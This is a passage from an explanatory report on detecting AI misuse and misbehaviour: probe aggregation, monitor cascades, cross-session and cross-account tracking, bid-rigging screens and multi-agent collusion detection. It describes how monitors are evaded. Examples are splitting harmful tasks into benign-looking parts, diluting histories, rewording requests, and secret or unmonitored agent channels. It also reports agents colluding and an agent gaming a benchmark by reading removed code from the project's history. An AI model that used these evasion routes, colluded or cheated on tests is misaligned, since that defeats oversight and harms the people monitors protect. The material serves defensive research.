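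Three of the probes that used a maximum missed no long attacks, but they flagged 6.5%, 44% and 82% of the benign long inputs. The probe that flagged 82% adds up the highest scores from 20 heads, which are separate sets of learned weights. If tokens were independent, a false alarm on one benign token in 500,000 would be enough to flag more than 80% of 900,000-token inputs. The researchers had also chosen the thresholds on short inputs, which have far fewer tokens that could trigger a false alarm. A threshold chosen on long inputs would have flagged fewer benign ones, though it might have missed some attacks.

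Kramár and colleagues selected a compromise for their further experiments. For each window of 10 tokens, the probe calculates an attention-weighted average,

v̄ₜ = Σ wⱼvⱼ / Σ wⱼ, summing over the 10 tokens that end at t,

where vⱼ is the score of token j. The result for the whole input is the largest v̄ₜ. The rest of the input cannot dilute a harmful passage, because the average never extends beyond 10 tokens. A single odd token also has less influence than under a plain maximum, unless it gets most of the weight in its window. This probe missed 3% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of the benign long inputs. *Segment-Level Coherence* describes a softer variant, in which a weighted average of all the windows replaces the maximum and the highest-scoring windows count most (*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) compares it with several older rules).

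An attention probe trained on long inputs did slightly better, with 1.3% missed and 1.2% flagged, but training it cost 22 times as much, mainly because the activations for long inputs don't fit in the training chips' memory. The rolling-window probe came close without that expense. An automated search through about 2,500 probe designs also arrived at rules based on a maximum, which suggests the researchers' preference for them was not just taste.

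The mean can still work well. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), probes that read only the model's response did consistently worse with learned attention weights than with a plain mean, especially on long responses. If a harmful response is harmful nearly throughout, averaging loses little signal, and having to learn which parts to weight adds a way to fail.

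### Gradual intent is a different problem

The long inputs tested dilution. The multi-turn conversations are closer to a test of accumulating evidence, because they begin with harmless or ambiguous cybersecurity questions and escalate over several turns. The selected probe still missed about 26% of attacks in these conversations.

Long attacks and multi-turn attacks are different problems. Training on long inputs cut the attention probe's miss rate from 88% to 1% on long attacks, but only from 36% to 29% on multi-turn attacks.

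The choice of rule also mattered much less for the conversations. A rough measure of how well a probe separates attacks from benign cases is the share of attacks it catches minus the share of benign cases it flags. On long inputs, this gap was 12 points for the attention probe and 96 for the selected one. On conversations, it was between 60 and 69 points for 10 of the 11 probes that used a small neural network. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which read the text itself, were in the same range. The probes that caught more attacks mostly flagged more benign conversations too. Judging from the percentages, there were only 61 benign conversations, so differences within that range mean little.

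Part of the reason may be that only 41 of the 3,175 training examples were multi-turn attacks. It may also be that none of the rules adds up evidence over a whole conversation. A window of 10 tokens is shorter than most sentences, so it can't combine evidence from two messages unless the language model's activations already do. Kramár and colleagues did not test a cumulative sum, the rule best suited to this kind of evidence, so their study doesn't show whether one would have helped.

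The 26% also depends on how the researchers traded missed attacks against false alarms. When they gave missed attacks a fifth of the weight, the same design missed 39% of multi-turn attacks and flagged only one of the 61 benign conversations. The test is probably easier than detecting the payroll theft, because every attack in it eventually becomes openly malicious, and a monitor can catch it then without combining evidence from earlier turns.

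### Sending uncertain cases to a stronger monitor

A language model that reads every input is expensive, so companies combine it with a cheap probe in a cascade. The probe scores everything, and only some of the inputs go on to the language model. If C₁ and C₂ are the costs of the two monitors and f is the share of inputs that the first one passes on, the cost per input is

C₁ + f × C₂

If a probe uses 0.1% as much compute as the language model and passes 5% of inputs on to it, the cascade uses 5.1% as much compute as running the language model on every input. Cunningham and colleagues found that their best cascades reduced compute more than tenfold with no significant loss of performance.

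In their design, the probe clears every input below a threshold and passes on the rest. Kramár and colleagues used two thresholds. Their probe clears inputs that score below the lower one, flags those above the upper one and sends only the uncertain ones in between to the language model. Combined with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the selected probe made fewer weighted errors than Flash alone, at about one fiftieth of the cost. The uncertainty ranges overlap widely, so the improvement in accuracy is less certain than the saving. The share of inputs sent to Flash at the best setting is unclear, because the paper gives 8% in one place and about 3% in another.

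Adding a weaker monitor can improve on using the stronger one alone. Suppose the probe sends 99% of attacks and 20% of benign inputs to the language model, which on its own would flag 90% of attacks and 2% of benign inputs. If their errors are independent, the cascade catches 89.1% of attacks and flags 0.4% of benign inputs. Compared with the language model alone, it loses less than one percentage point of detection and removes four fifths of the false alarms. Cunningham and colleagues saw this effect in some of their cascades, but they warn that it may disappear against a real attacker. If an attacker can keep the probe's score low, the language model never checks the attack.

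Harm spread across weak signals can get past the probe without any such effort. If a cascade passes on only single steps that score above 0.3, the language model never sees any of the raised run, so its skill at connecting evidence doesn't help. A company could instead call the language model when a cumulative sum of the scores gets high enough, and give it the whole run to read. This would help with accumulating evidence but not with the hard version of conjunctive harm, because it works only if the probe scores harmful steps slightly higher than honest ones.

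Cascades can have more than two stages. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) outlines a system for the company's internal traffic with activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and a human response. Each added stage can reduce the false alarms that reach people, but no later stage can recover a case that an earlier one has cleared.

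### When a learned combiner can do better

All six rules work on scores, which leave out what each step was about. If each of the six payroll changes scores 0.05, no formula applied to the scores can show whether the changes all concern Dana Ortiz or each concern a different employee.

*Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) treats a probe's scores on a model's written reasoning as a time series and calculates features such as their trend, their peaks and how long they stay high. A classifier trained on such features could learn to flag both a spike and a slow rise, without anyone having to choose between the mean and the maximum in advance. The classifier would still miss the payroll theft if every change had an ordinary score.

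To capture how steps relate to each other, a combiner needs access to their content and a way to remember it. Alfano and colleagues' probe has both. It reduces the activations at each token to 64 features and maintains a memory of 128 numbers. The probe uses a design known as a minGRU, which updates each number h in the memory by

hₜ = (1 − zₜ) × hₜ₋₁ + zₜ × cₜ

where cₜ is new information from the current token and zₜ is between 0 and 1. This is the EMA formula, except that the probe calculates zₜ afresh from each token instead of using one half every time. One number could therefore record a new bank account (zₜ near 1) and then hold that record through hours of routine work (zₜ near 0). Another could do the same for a large payment. With a suitable threshold, the probe could then raise an alarm only when both numbers are high. A sum of suspicion scores could not tell that combination from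 two new bank accounts if both kinds of change had the same score. Alfano and colleagues did not test whether their probe learned any combinations like this.

They found that the memory needs a lot of data to be useful. With 10,000 labeled chunks, the probe with memory did about as well as one that scores each token separately. With about a million, it was clearly better at locating harmful chunks. Its partial AUROC, which counts only false positive rates up to 10% and is scaled so that chance is 0.5, was 0.884, compared with 0.835 for the probe without memory. The gap was much smaller for judging whole runs, where the probe scored 0.950 with memory and 0.939 without. A company that only wants to know which runs to review would gain little from the memory on this kind of data, where many harmful runs probably contain a chunk that is suspicious on its own.

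The type of label matters as much as the number of labels. Alfano and colleagues trained the same design with one label per run, and its partial AUROC for locating harmful requests was about 0.64, compared with 0.90 when trained on chunk labels. Run labels were slightly better for judging whole runs (0.958 against 0.947), and they don't require anyone to decide which of six ordinary-looking changes is the harmful one.

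The language model that labeled the chunks read the conversation up to that point, so a label can reflect how a step combines with earlier ones. Ortiz's new bank account would get a harmless label at 09:10, but the $4,800 payment at 14:05 could get a harmful one. The researchers left a chunk unlabeled if the labeling questions led to conflicting answers, and excluded it from both the training objective and the test. That makes the labels more reliable but probably removes many of the cases where the evidence is weak.

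A rough calculation shows how much data a combiner might need to learn a dangerous pair of cues. Suppose there are 1,000 possible cues, each present in 10% of runs. In harmful runs, two of them never appear without each other, while all the other cues are independent. Kramár and colleagues' training set contained 41 multi-turn attacks. In 41 harmful runs, the dangerous pair would appear in about four, but around 380 other pairs would also appear in at least four by chance. In 1,000 harmful runs, the dangerous pair would appear in about 100 and a typical pair in about 10, so the dangerous pair would be easy to identify.

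There are far more combinations of three or more cues than there are pairs, and real cues are rarely this tidy. Each cue would also have to be equally common in benign and harmful runs, as in the matched pairs that keep a classifier from relying on vocabulary. Ordinary records of attacks are unlikely to have this balance.

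## Can harm be found across separate sessions and accounts?

If a dishonest clerk spreads the six payroll requests over six conversations or accounts, a monitor that starts afresh with each one has only one change to score. No aggregation rule will help until someone works out which conversations belong together.

### Three documented cases

On January 1, 2025, Matthew Livelsberger, a US Army soldier, blew up a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas, causing minor injuries to seven people. According to Fortune's *Man who exploded Tesla Cybertruck outside Trump hotel used ChatGPT* (2025), he had asked ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. Hobby shooters and people planning a party might ask the same things. Police connected the questions only after the explosion, when they read his searches.

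Some of the questions were less innocent than this suggests. A reporter put all 22 to ChatGPT again for the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Was AI a catalyst in the Cybertruck explosion?* (2025). ChatGPT answered 21 and refused one about making sure that the explosives went off. The local sheriff doubted that anyone could have flagged the questions before the attack, but Tom's Hardware reported that Livelsberger asked them within about an hour. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) uses the attack as its first example of misuse spread over separate contexts, but a monitor that read one hour of one user's questions would probably have had all the evidence.

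The second case lasted much longer. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation against about 30 organizations, which the company attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers' software split each intrusion into technical tasks that looked legitimate in isolation, such as checking whether a login worked. The operators also told Claude that they worked for cybersecurity firms and were testing defenses. At its peak, the operation sent several requests a second, too many for a person to type. The sustained activity eventually triggered detection, and Anthropic spent the next ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts as it found them. A handful of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the same method has since spread to every class of attacker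 the company investigated, including lone individuals.

In the third case, coordination was the main evidence. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy its models' abilities through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. The accounts had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, an average of roughly 700 each. A typical prompt asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning, which many honest users also want. But variations of that prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts. Some accounts also shared payment methods and coordinated the timing of their requests.

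The journalist Lichtenberg (2026) describes the accusation as part of a long debate about where fraud ends and standard industry practice begins. The case is therefore better evidence that a provider can detect coordination than that the coordination was harmful.

In both of Anthropic's cases, the scale of the activity helped reveal it, but someone who needs only six answers would not generate enough activity to be detected this way.

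### The same tasks, whole and in parts

Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, measured how much an agent's refusals depend on seeing the whole task. Their benchmark, DecompBench, contains 253 harmful tasks, such as altering salaries and falsifying audit logs, set in a simulated workplace with databases, file storage and chat. A language model rewrote each task as three to nine smaller requests. The agents received either the whole task or the parts one at a time, with the conversation history cleared after each part.

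| | Whole task | In parts |
|---|---|---|
| Refused, six agents | 88.3–96.4% | 5.5–16.6% |
| Refused, Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.8% | 1.8% |
| Fully completed, six agents | At most 2.8% | 42.7–68.3% |
| Fully completed, Qwen3-Coder-30B | 15.7% | 32.0% |

The six agents included GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, so this weakness is not limited to older models. Refusals dropped even though a task split into parts counted as refused if the agent refused any one part. When an agent failed to finish a split task, it was usually because of a technical mistake.

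Without the history, an agent asked for the fourth part had no way to know about the first three, so these results do not show that the agents reasoned badly. The experiment measures the effect of losing the history. It does not show how often the same agents would have connected the parts if they had kept it.

Three guard models, which also saw one part at a time, labeled about 97% of the parts benign. People who checked a sample of 150 agreed with those labels at least 94% of the time. If the flagged 3% were spread independently over tasks with six parts, about 17% of the tasks would contain at least one flagged part. These parts are close to the theoretical case in which no monitor that sees one part at a time can do better than chance.

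The parts did come together in the simulated company's own systems, so a company protecting its own records can link requests by what they affect, whoever sent them. In the payroll case, a search for everything that concerns Dana Ortiz would find the bank account, the email address and the payment. It would miss the approval limit, the payroll date and the log setting, because those apply to everyone. An AI provider whose users collect answers and combine them elsewhere has no shared record to search, so it has to link the requests themselves.

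### Keeping each user's most suspicious requests

Brown and colleagues built a stateful monitor that follows one user across sessions. It works in four steps.

1. A guard model, Llama Guard 3 8B, scores each request by itself. The researchers had trained it on examples of the same kinds of attack.
2. The monitor keeps the user's 30 highest-scoring requests, whichever session they came from. The simulated histories had between 10 and 400 requests.
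3. A classifier reads the saved requests together, from most to least suspicious, and labels the user harmful or benign.
4. If the label is harmful, the provider refuses that user's later requests.

The test used questions about hazardous biology and cybersecurity, each split into smaller ones. The harmful requests came from questions that safety-trained models refuse, and the benign ones from questions they answer. With the trained Llama Guard as the classifier, AUROC rose from 0.76 for single requests to 0.79 when it read 30 saved requests together. The larger Llama 3 70B did worse on single requests (0.71), since it had no special training, but much better on 30 together (0.86).

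A simpler monitor reads only a user's most recent requests, up to about 100. It worked well when around half of an attacker's requests were harmful, but an attacker can send enough harmless requests that the monitor no longer reads the harmful ones. If eight harmful requests are spread evenly through a history of 400, the last 100 include only two. The stateful monitor can keep all eight if they score among the top 30.

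Harmless requests weakened the stateful monitor too. Its precision (the share of flagged users who were attackers) fell as harmful requests made up a smaller share of each attacker's history. An attacker whose requests are mostly harmless looks much like an ordinary user, so a threshold low enough to catch the attacker also flags more ordinary users.

The test is closer to accumulating evidence in a diluted history than to detecting conjunctive harm. Brown and colleagues simulated attackers by mixing harmful and harmless prompts at random, so the classifier could succeed by noticing that a history looked suspicious overall, without reconstructing a plan. The trained guard model may also have been helped by learning traces of GPT-4.1's style, because GPT-4.1 had rewritten the questions behind the harmful prompts but not those behind the benign ones.

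Like a cascade, this monitor loses any request that does not look suspicious by itself. Suppose a clerk makes 400 requests, and the six payroll changes score no differently from the other 394. The chance that all six are among the 30 saved requests is about one in nine million.

### Recording what a user has obtained

*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) describes a monitor that keeps an inventory of components for each user instead of a list of suspicious requests. Experts first list the components that each kind of attack requires. After every session, a language model marks which of them the AI system's answers supplied, and the monitor adds any new ones to the user's inventory. It flags the user once the inventory holds a large enough share of the components for any one attack. A component stays in the inventory however harmless it looked at the time, so this design suits conjunctive harm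 better.

The researchers compared three monitors on 336 simulated histories. The last figure in the table follows from their published F1 score.

| What the monitor judges | Attackers caught | Alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 44.6% | 96.2% |
| The 20 most suspicious messages from all sessions | 72.0% | 94.5% |
| The inventory of components | 75.0% | About 95% |

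Most of the improvement came from simply joining the sessions. The inventory's lead over the list of messages was three percentage points, or about five attackers if half the histories were harmful. Its advantage was clearer when an attacker filled the record with copies of one session. With 25 copies, the share of attackers caught using the list of messages fell from 59% to 43%, because the copies crowded out other evidence. The share caught using the inventory fell from 73% to 66%.

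An inventory that only grows can also make innocent users look suspicious. A web developer who builds login pages one month and email tools the next may eventually have built most of the components of a fraud. The study covered two kinds of harm, both on the experts' list, so its results don't apply to attacks that the experts did not foresee.

### Linking accounts by what they ask

Neither of these monitors would connect requests from six accounts. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that groups requests with similar meanings, whoever sent them. A language model first scores how suspicious each request is. If a new request scores high, or if the highest scores in its group have a high enough total, the same model reads the group's most suspicious requests together and decides whether to refuse the new one.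 This second reading is rare, so about 99% of requests take hardly any longer than with an ordinary monitor.

The researchers hid divided cyberattacks among harmless conversations and compared this monitor with one that judged each conversation separately.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Separate | 75.0% | 2.72% |
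| 10 | Grouped | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Separate | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Grouped | 65.8% | 1.47% |

The grouped monitor had to refuse 4.3% of harmless conversations to catch 85% of the attacks in the busier traffic, compared with 9.0% for the separate monitor. Grouping helps, but an attack counted as caught if the monitor refused any one of its requests, and a real attacker could continue from another account after a refusal.

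Six people who knew how the monitor worked spent two months trying to get past it. They found that changing the vocabulary could put related requests in different groups, so the researchers had the monitor compare each request with several groups. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because people tried variants of the same trick from one account after another.

Similarity works well for linking the parts when they all concern one software system. It would be less useful for the payroll theft, where a request about a mailbox and a request about log storage have little in common except their effect on Ortiz.

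### Summarizing and clustering large volumes of use

All of these monitors look for a specified kind of harm. Providers also search their traffic for patterns nobody has described in advance. *Clio* (2024) presents Anthropic's system for this, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) outlines its main stages.

1. A language model extracts short descriptions from each conversation, such as the task the user wanted done, and leaves out personal details.
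2. A second model turns each description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a standard algorithm, k-means, groups descriptions whose numbers are close together.
3. A third model summarizes each group. Clio discards groups that contain too few conversations or users, for example fewer than 50 conversations.
4. A fourth model checks the summaries for personal information and grades them from 1 to 5.

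Analysts can then move from a broad category, such as writing assistance, to narrower ones. A group with thousands of nearly identical prompts from new accounts would stand out. But the six payroll requests would fall into about six groups, each full of honest requests, and a group of only one attacker's conversations would be too small to keep. Brown and colleagues also point out that Clio's developers published no measurements of how well it finds coordinated abuse.

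*Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, describes a method developed at Anthropic to monitor Claude's ability to operate a computer. A model summarizes each interaction and then summarizes the summaries, which gives a reviewer an overview of how someone uses the system. For example, one click on an advertisement isn't evidence of harm, but thousands could be click fraud or a developer testing a website. Sumers and colleagues call the method early research.

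Its weak point is the first summary, because the model has to choose which details to keep before it is clear which ones will matter. "Updated the approval limit" is a fair summary of one payroll change, but it omits the new limit of $5,000, which matters only when seen together with a payment of $4,800.

In a newer example that looks at whole accounts, Anthropic summarized the activity of 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and used the findings to update its classifiers and probes. Because the analysis included only accounts that Anthropic had already caught, it cannot show which kinds of account Anthropic misses.

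### Ten attackers among a million users

Suppose a provider has a million users, ten of whom are attackers, and a monitor that catches nine of the ten. The share of flagged users who are attackers depends almost entirely on how many innocent users the monitor flags.

| Innocent users flagged | Number of people | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.09% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 8% |
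| 0.001% | 10 | 47% |

At a false-alarm rate of 1%, a reviewer who spends ten minutes on each alarm would need most of a working year to check them all. A rate of 0.001% would make the work easy, but nobody has tested these monitors at a rate near that low. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.001%, a researcher would have to run the monitor on about 300,000 innocent users without a false alarm.

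False alarms also add up over a user's conversations, as they do over the steps of a run. The grouped monitor's lowest published false alarm rate is 1.47% of harmless conversations. If its errors were independent, even that rate would mean refusing about a quarter of innocent users at least once in 20 conversations.

Linking a user's sessions is worthwhile despite these numbers because the likelihood ratios of independent signals multiply. The prior odds that a user is an attacker are 1 to 99,999. Nine independent signals, each with a likelihood ratio of 4 like the missing ticket numbers, multiply those odds by about 262,000 and raise the probability to 72%. If the signals are spread across nine unlinked accounts, one per account, the probability for each account is only about 1 in 25,000.

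An attacker who opens many accounts also makes attacking accounts more common. Suppose one operation owned 24,000 of the million accounts. If a monitor caught 90% of them and flagged 1% of the other accounts, 69% of its alarms would be correct. The 90% is optimistic because each account would contain less evidence, but very large operations are still easier to detect than ten careful individuals.

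### Privacy and legitimate research

To link sessions, a provider has to keep information about every user, though nearly all of them are innocent. It might not have to keep much. The monitor from 2025 needs only each user's 30 most suspicious requests, but these may well include the person's most private questions about drugs, illness or violence. An inventory of components needs only a list of yes-or-no marks, which a provider could keep after deleting the conversations, but a reviewer checking an alarm would then have nothing to read.

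Clio removes personal details instead, and that protection may be imperfect. *CLIOPATRA* studies how to extract private information from Clio's output, and *CanaryBench* (2026) tests for leaks in summaries of grouped conversations. Clio also discards small groups, which protects individuals but hides lone attackers. A provider could limit the damage from a leak by deleting saved evidence after a few months, but an attacker could wait until that evidence is gone.

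Most false alarms would involve people with good reasons to ask dangerous questions. Even the better version of the 2025 monitor, with an AUROC of 0.86, would rank a random benign user as more suspicious than a random attacker 14% of the time, and its benign users were also asking about hazardous subjects. WDBO reported in a September 2026 Associated Press story that Anthropic's latest models already have stronger restrictions on biological research that could also be used to make weapons.

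Providers could verify researchers and give them more freedom. Verification has to rest on more than what users say about themselves, since the espionage group posed as security testers. According to Anthropic, fraudsters most often exploited accounts for education, security research programs and startups, and the company has tightened its checks on all three. A milder response to an alarm would also help. The 2025 monitor cuts a user off, but a provider could have a person read the saved requests first, if the false positive rate is low enough for reviewers to keep up.

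### New accounts and other providers

A monitor that tracks accounts can no longer follow an attacker who opens a new one. Brown and colleagues reply that each new account takes time to set up and needs a means of payment, that providers could rely on the identity checks banks already make, and that switching accounts can look unusual. Shared payment methods helped expose the copying campaigns, but new accounts replaced the banned ones. One network of resellers ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with requests from unrelated customers, so a provider that treated the whole network as one user would have blamed those customers too.

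The owner of a misused account may also be a victim. In one case from Anthropic's September 2026 report, criminals spent about three weeks using a company's stolen API key, the credential that lets its software call the model. In such a case, the company's honest history would make the thieves' activity look less suspicious unless the monitor looks for a change in behavior, as CUSUM does. Isak and Dressman suggest linking activity by payment method, device or network address as well as by account, but they have not tested this.

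An attacker can also divide the requests between companies. Anthropic acknowledges that it sees only how Claude is used. Companies usually respond by sharing information, which has had some success. Observations from other companies helped Anthropic identify who was behind some of the copying, and it now passes technical indicators to other AI developers, cloud companies and authorities. Just Security reports that three leading US developers, including OpenAI, disclosed such copying in February 2026.

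Two companies can use indicators such as a network address to tell that they have the same customer. To tell whether a harmless answer from one completes a harmless answer from the other, they would also have to compare what the customer asked, which makes the privacy problem worse. Even then, they would have no record of how the attacker split the task and combined the answers if, as Brown and colleagues assume, the attacker did this with a weaker model on a private computer.

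## Can collusion be detected when each agent looks normal?

A company that runs several agents can compare all their records, which competing AI providers can't easily do. It still has to know what to look for, because collusion is a relation between agents and may not show up in any one agent's record. The evidence may be that the agents' actions are correlated, that one acts just after another, or that their actions complement each other, as when one payroll agent raises an approval limit and another makes a payment just below it.

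### Two bidding agents

Suppose a city regularly asks two paving companies to bid on road repairs, and each company leaves the bidding to an AI agent. Each agent bids $100,000 on half of the contracts and $120,000 on the other half, depending on how busy its crews are. The lower bid wins, and a coin toss settles ties. If the companies are busy at unrelated times, both agents bid high on a quarter of the contracts. The city pays $120,000 for those and $100,000 for the rest, an average of $105,000.

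Now suppose the agents secretly agree to bid high on the same contracts, which they pick at random. Each agent still bids $120,000 half the time, so its own bids look the same as before. By Hu and Wang's theorem, no monitor that reads only one agent's bids can do better than chance. But the city pays the high price for half of the contracts, so the average price rises to $110,000.

The agreement is visible only when someone compares the bids. Honest agents' bids match on half the contracts and colluding agents' bids always match, so each match has a likelihood ratio of 2 in favor of collusion. Ten matches in a row have a combined ratio of 1,024.

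### Screening bids for cartels

Economists have tested bids for signs of collusion since at least the 1980s. They use statistics called screens to flag suspicious tenders or markets for further investigation. The variance screen flags tenders whose bids are unusually close together. In a typical bid-rigging cartel, the firms choose a winner and its price, and the others submit slightly higher "cover bids" to make the tender look competitive.

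*Machine learning with screens for detecting bid-rigging cartels* (Huber and Imhof, 2019) tested this and other screens on 584 Swiss road-construction tenders. Cartels had rigged 299 of them. The other 285 came from the same four markets after the cartel collapsed or an investigation began.

Two screens contributed most to detection. The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation of the bids divided by their average. The normalized distance is the gap between the two lowest bids divided by the average gap between neighboring bids. The first two rows of the table show invented tenders, and the last two show averages from the Swiss data.

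| Tender | Coefficient of variation | Normalized distance |
|---|---|---|
| Bids of 100, 104, 105 and 106 | 2.5% | 2.0 |
| Bids of 100, 103, 110 and 118 | 7.4% | 0.5 |
| Average, cartel periods | 3.4% | 2.2 |
| Average, competitive periods | 8.1% | 1.0 |

Cartel bids were closer together overall, but the winning bid was further from the rest. Huber and Imhof combined these screens with others, such as the skewness of the bids, in two machine learning models. For each of 100 random splits, they trained the models on three quarters of the tenders and tested them on the rest. Each model classified 84% of tenders correctly. One wrongly flagged 18% of competitive tenders and missed 14% of rigged ones, and the other wrongly flagged 15% and missed 17%. Without the two best screens, accuracy was still 83%, because the other screens carried much of the same information.

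Raising the predicted probability needed to flag a tender from 0.5 to 0.7 cut false alarms to about 10% of honest tenders, but raised the share of rigged tenders missed to about 30%. If 50 of 1,000 tenders were rigged, such a model would flag 35 of them and 95 honest ones, so 27% of its alarms would be correct. Huber and Imhof therefore look at the share of tenders flagged in a market. They suggest opening an investigation if the share is above 50% and looking more closely if it is between 20% and 50%. If false alarms were independent, the chance of flagging 10 or more of 20 honest tenders would be about 1 in 140,000.

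The data were unusually clean, since every bidder in the cartel periods belonged to the cartel. An honest outsider's bid can widen the spread, diluting the pattern enough to hide it. *A Machine Learning Approach for Flagging Incomplete Bid-rigging Cartels* (2020) addresses this by calculating the screens for every subgroup of three or four bids in a tender. A tender with six bids has 35 such subgroups. The model then receives the mean, median, maximum and minimum of each screen across the subgroups, so a suspicious subgroup can still stand out.

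### When honest bidders look like a cartel

The main objection to screens is that honest firms can produce the same pattern. If asphalt costs more for both paving companies in the same months, their agents will both bid high without any agreement. Two agents that use the same language model and read the same market data may also independently choose the same price. In either case, the ratio of 1,024 is wrong, because honest bids would match much more than half the time. A shared cause can also produce false alarms in many tenders at once, which weakens the rule based on the share of flagged tenders.

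Using several screens helps a little. Similar costs bring all the bids closer together, but they don't obviously explain a gap between the lowest bid and the rest. An investigator could also adjust for costs directly, but Huber and Imhof point out that cost data are hard to get without alerting the firms, and that one well-known cost-based test missed many rigged tenders when Imhof applied it to one of the same cartels.

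Their main reply is that a screen only shows where to look. Investigators should then check whether the same firms keep meeting in suspicious tenders, whether those tenders are in one region, and whether the firms take turns winning. Sharing an asphalt supplier doesn't explain why firms would take turns, but being busy might, since a company that has just won a contract has fewer crews free for the next one. Screening also has outright critics. The UK competition authority released a screening tool for public buyers in 2017, and the subtitle of *'Screening for Cartels' in Public Procurement* (2019) suggests that the tool may be "fool's gold".

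### Comparing agents with a baseline

Researchers can run AI agents with and without an opportunity to collude, which makes shared causes easier to rule out. Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Colosseum*, did this with teams of agents that had to divide up software tasks, transfer hospital patients or schedule meetings. Each agent's reward was known, so the researchers could calculate its regret, which is how much more it could have earned by changing only its own action. They then calculated

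coalition advantage = average regret of the other agents − average regret of the suspected colluders

If the suspects' average regret is 0.05 and everyone else's is 0.25, the suspects' advantage is 0.20. If their advantage is 0.15 when all the agents share one public channel, only 0.05 can be attributed to the secret channel.

Two agents shared a secret channel and had either their ordinary instructions alone or an added instruction to maximize their joint reward. A language model also rated their messages for collusion from 0 to 5.

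| Result, compared with one public channel | Secret channel only | Also instructed to favor each other |
|---|---|---|
| Models with a higher coalition advantage | 11 of 19 | 15 of 19 |
| Models whose messages scored at least 1 point higher | 2 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that most models tend to collude when they have a secret channel, but 11 out of 19 models is weak evidence. If the channel made no difference and each model's advantage was equally likely to rise or fall, 11 or more would rise about 32% of the time, and 15 or more would rise about 1% of the time. The secret channel also gave the two agents more room to communicate, which could help them even if they used it innocently. In one example, an agent without the added instruction tells its partner which task it is taking and suggests avoiding duplicates.

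Agents' messages often didn't match their actions. Some agents planned collusion in their messages but then chose ordinary actions, while others gained an advantage without saying anything suspicious. A monitor that reads only the conversation would miss the second group. The method is also limited as a monitor because it needs a known reward for every agent and a list of suspects.

### Finding patterns that nobody described in advance

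A cartel screen requires someone to know how rigging affects bids. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) presents a tool that needs no description of the harm, only two or more groups of runs to compare. It works in four steps.

1. A language model summarizes each action and its apparent purpose in about 20 words, leaving out details of the particular task.
2. As in Clio, a second model turns the summaries into numbers. An algorithm then places the actions on a flat map, with similar ones close together.
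3. For each group, the tool estimates how densely its actions cover each part of the map and subtracts the average density of the other groups.
4. A person reads actions from the areas where the difference is largest. The tool favors actions that are far from those already read, so the reviewer does not see the same thing repeatedly.

The tests involved single agents that cheated on programming benchmarks. In one benchmark, Commit0, agents had to rewrite code that had been removed, but the original was still in the project's history. The tool's map showed that the model MiniMax-M2.5 looked through this history unusually often. After the benchmark's maintainers removed the history, the model's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%. Looking through a project's history is normal for a programmer. When Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 a similar action from another benchmark, it described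 the action as routine until they told it about the loophole.

The table shows how many actions a reviewer would have to read, on average, to reach the first confirmed case of cheating.

| Order of review | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hodoscope | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Hodoscope without comparing groups | 1 | 62 | 4 |
| Random | 6 | 91 | 29 |

Compared with random review, the tool reduced the number of actions a reviewer had to check before reaching a cheating one by a factor of 6 on Commit0 and 23 on ImpossibleBench. On Commit0, that saves only five actions. These figures assume that the reviewer recognizes the cheating action. Comparing groups made a large difference on only one of the three benchmarks. On the other two, starting with the group's most frequent actions worked nearly as well.

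In its current form, the tool would not detect the paving agents' agreement, because it maps single actions and each agent makes the same bids as before. It would need to treat each pair of bids as one item, which would show that pairs of high bids are twice as common as among honest agents. Even then, it would miss the pattern if every company in the comparison used the same bidding software, because it can find only differences between groups. It can also miss harm that occurs in a single run, since a few actions may not form a visible cluster.

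### Reading several agents' activations

Agents can also communicate through unmonitored channels. Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026) note in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* that agents in the OpenAI incident involving Hugging Face used a flaw in a package manager to create such channels and coordinate their attacks. Rose and colleagues therefore look for collusion in agents' activations.

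In their main test, four agents discuss a case and vote between two options. In half of the runs, two agents receive instructions to steer the vote toward the worse option and can plan this in private first. A probe gives each agent a score, and an aggregation rule turns the four scores into one. The simplest rule takes the highest score. Another, Deception Split, compares the agents with each other. With the scores ordered from highest to lowest, it calculates

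½(s₁ + s₂) − ½(s₃ + s₄)

If an alarming topic raises all four agents' scores to 2, the maximum is 2 but the split is 0. If only two agents score 2 and the others score 0, the maximum and the split are both 2. So a cause that affects every agent equally can leave the split unchanged.

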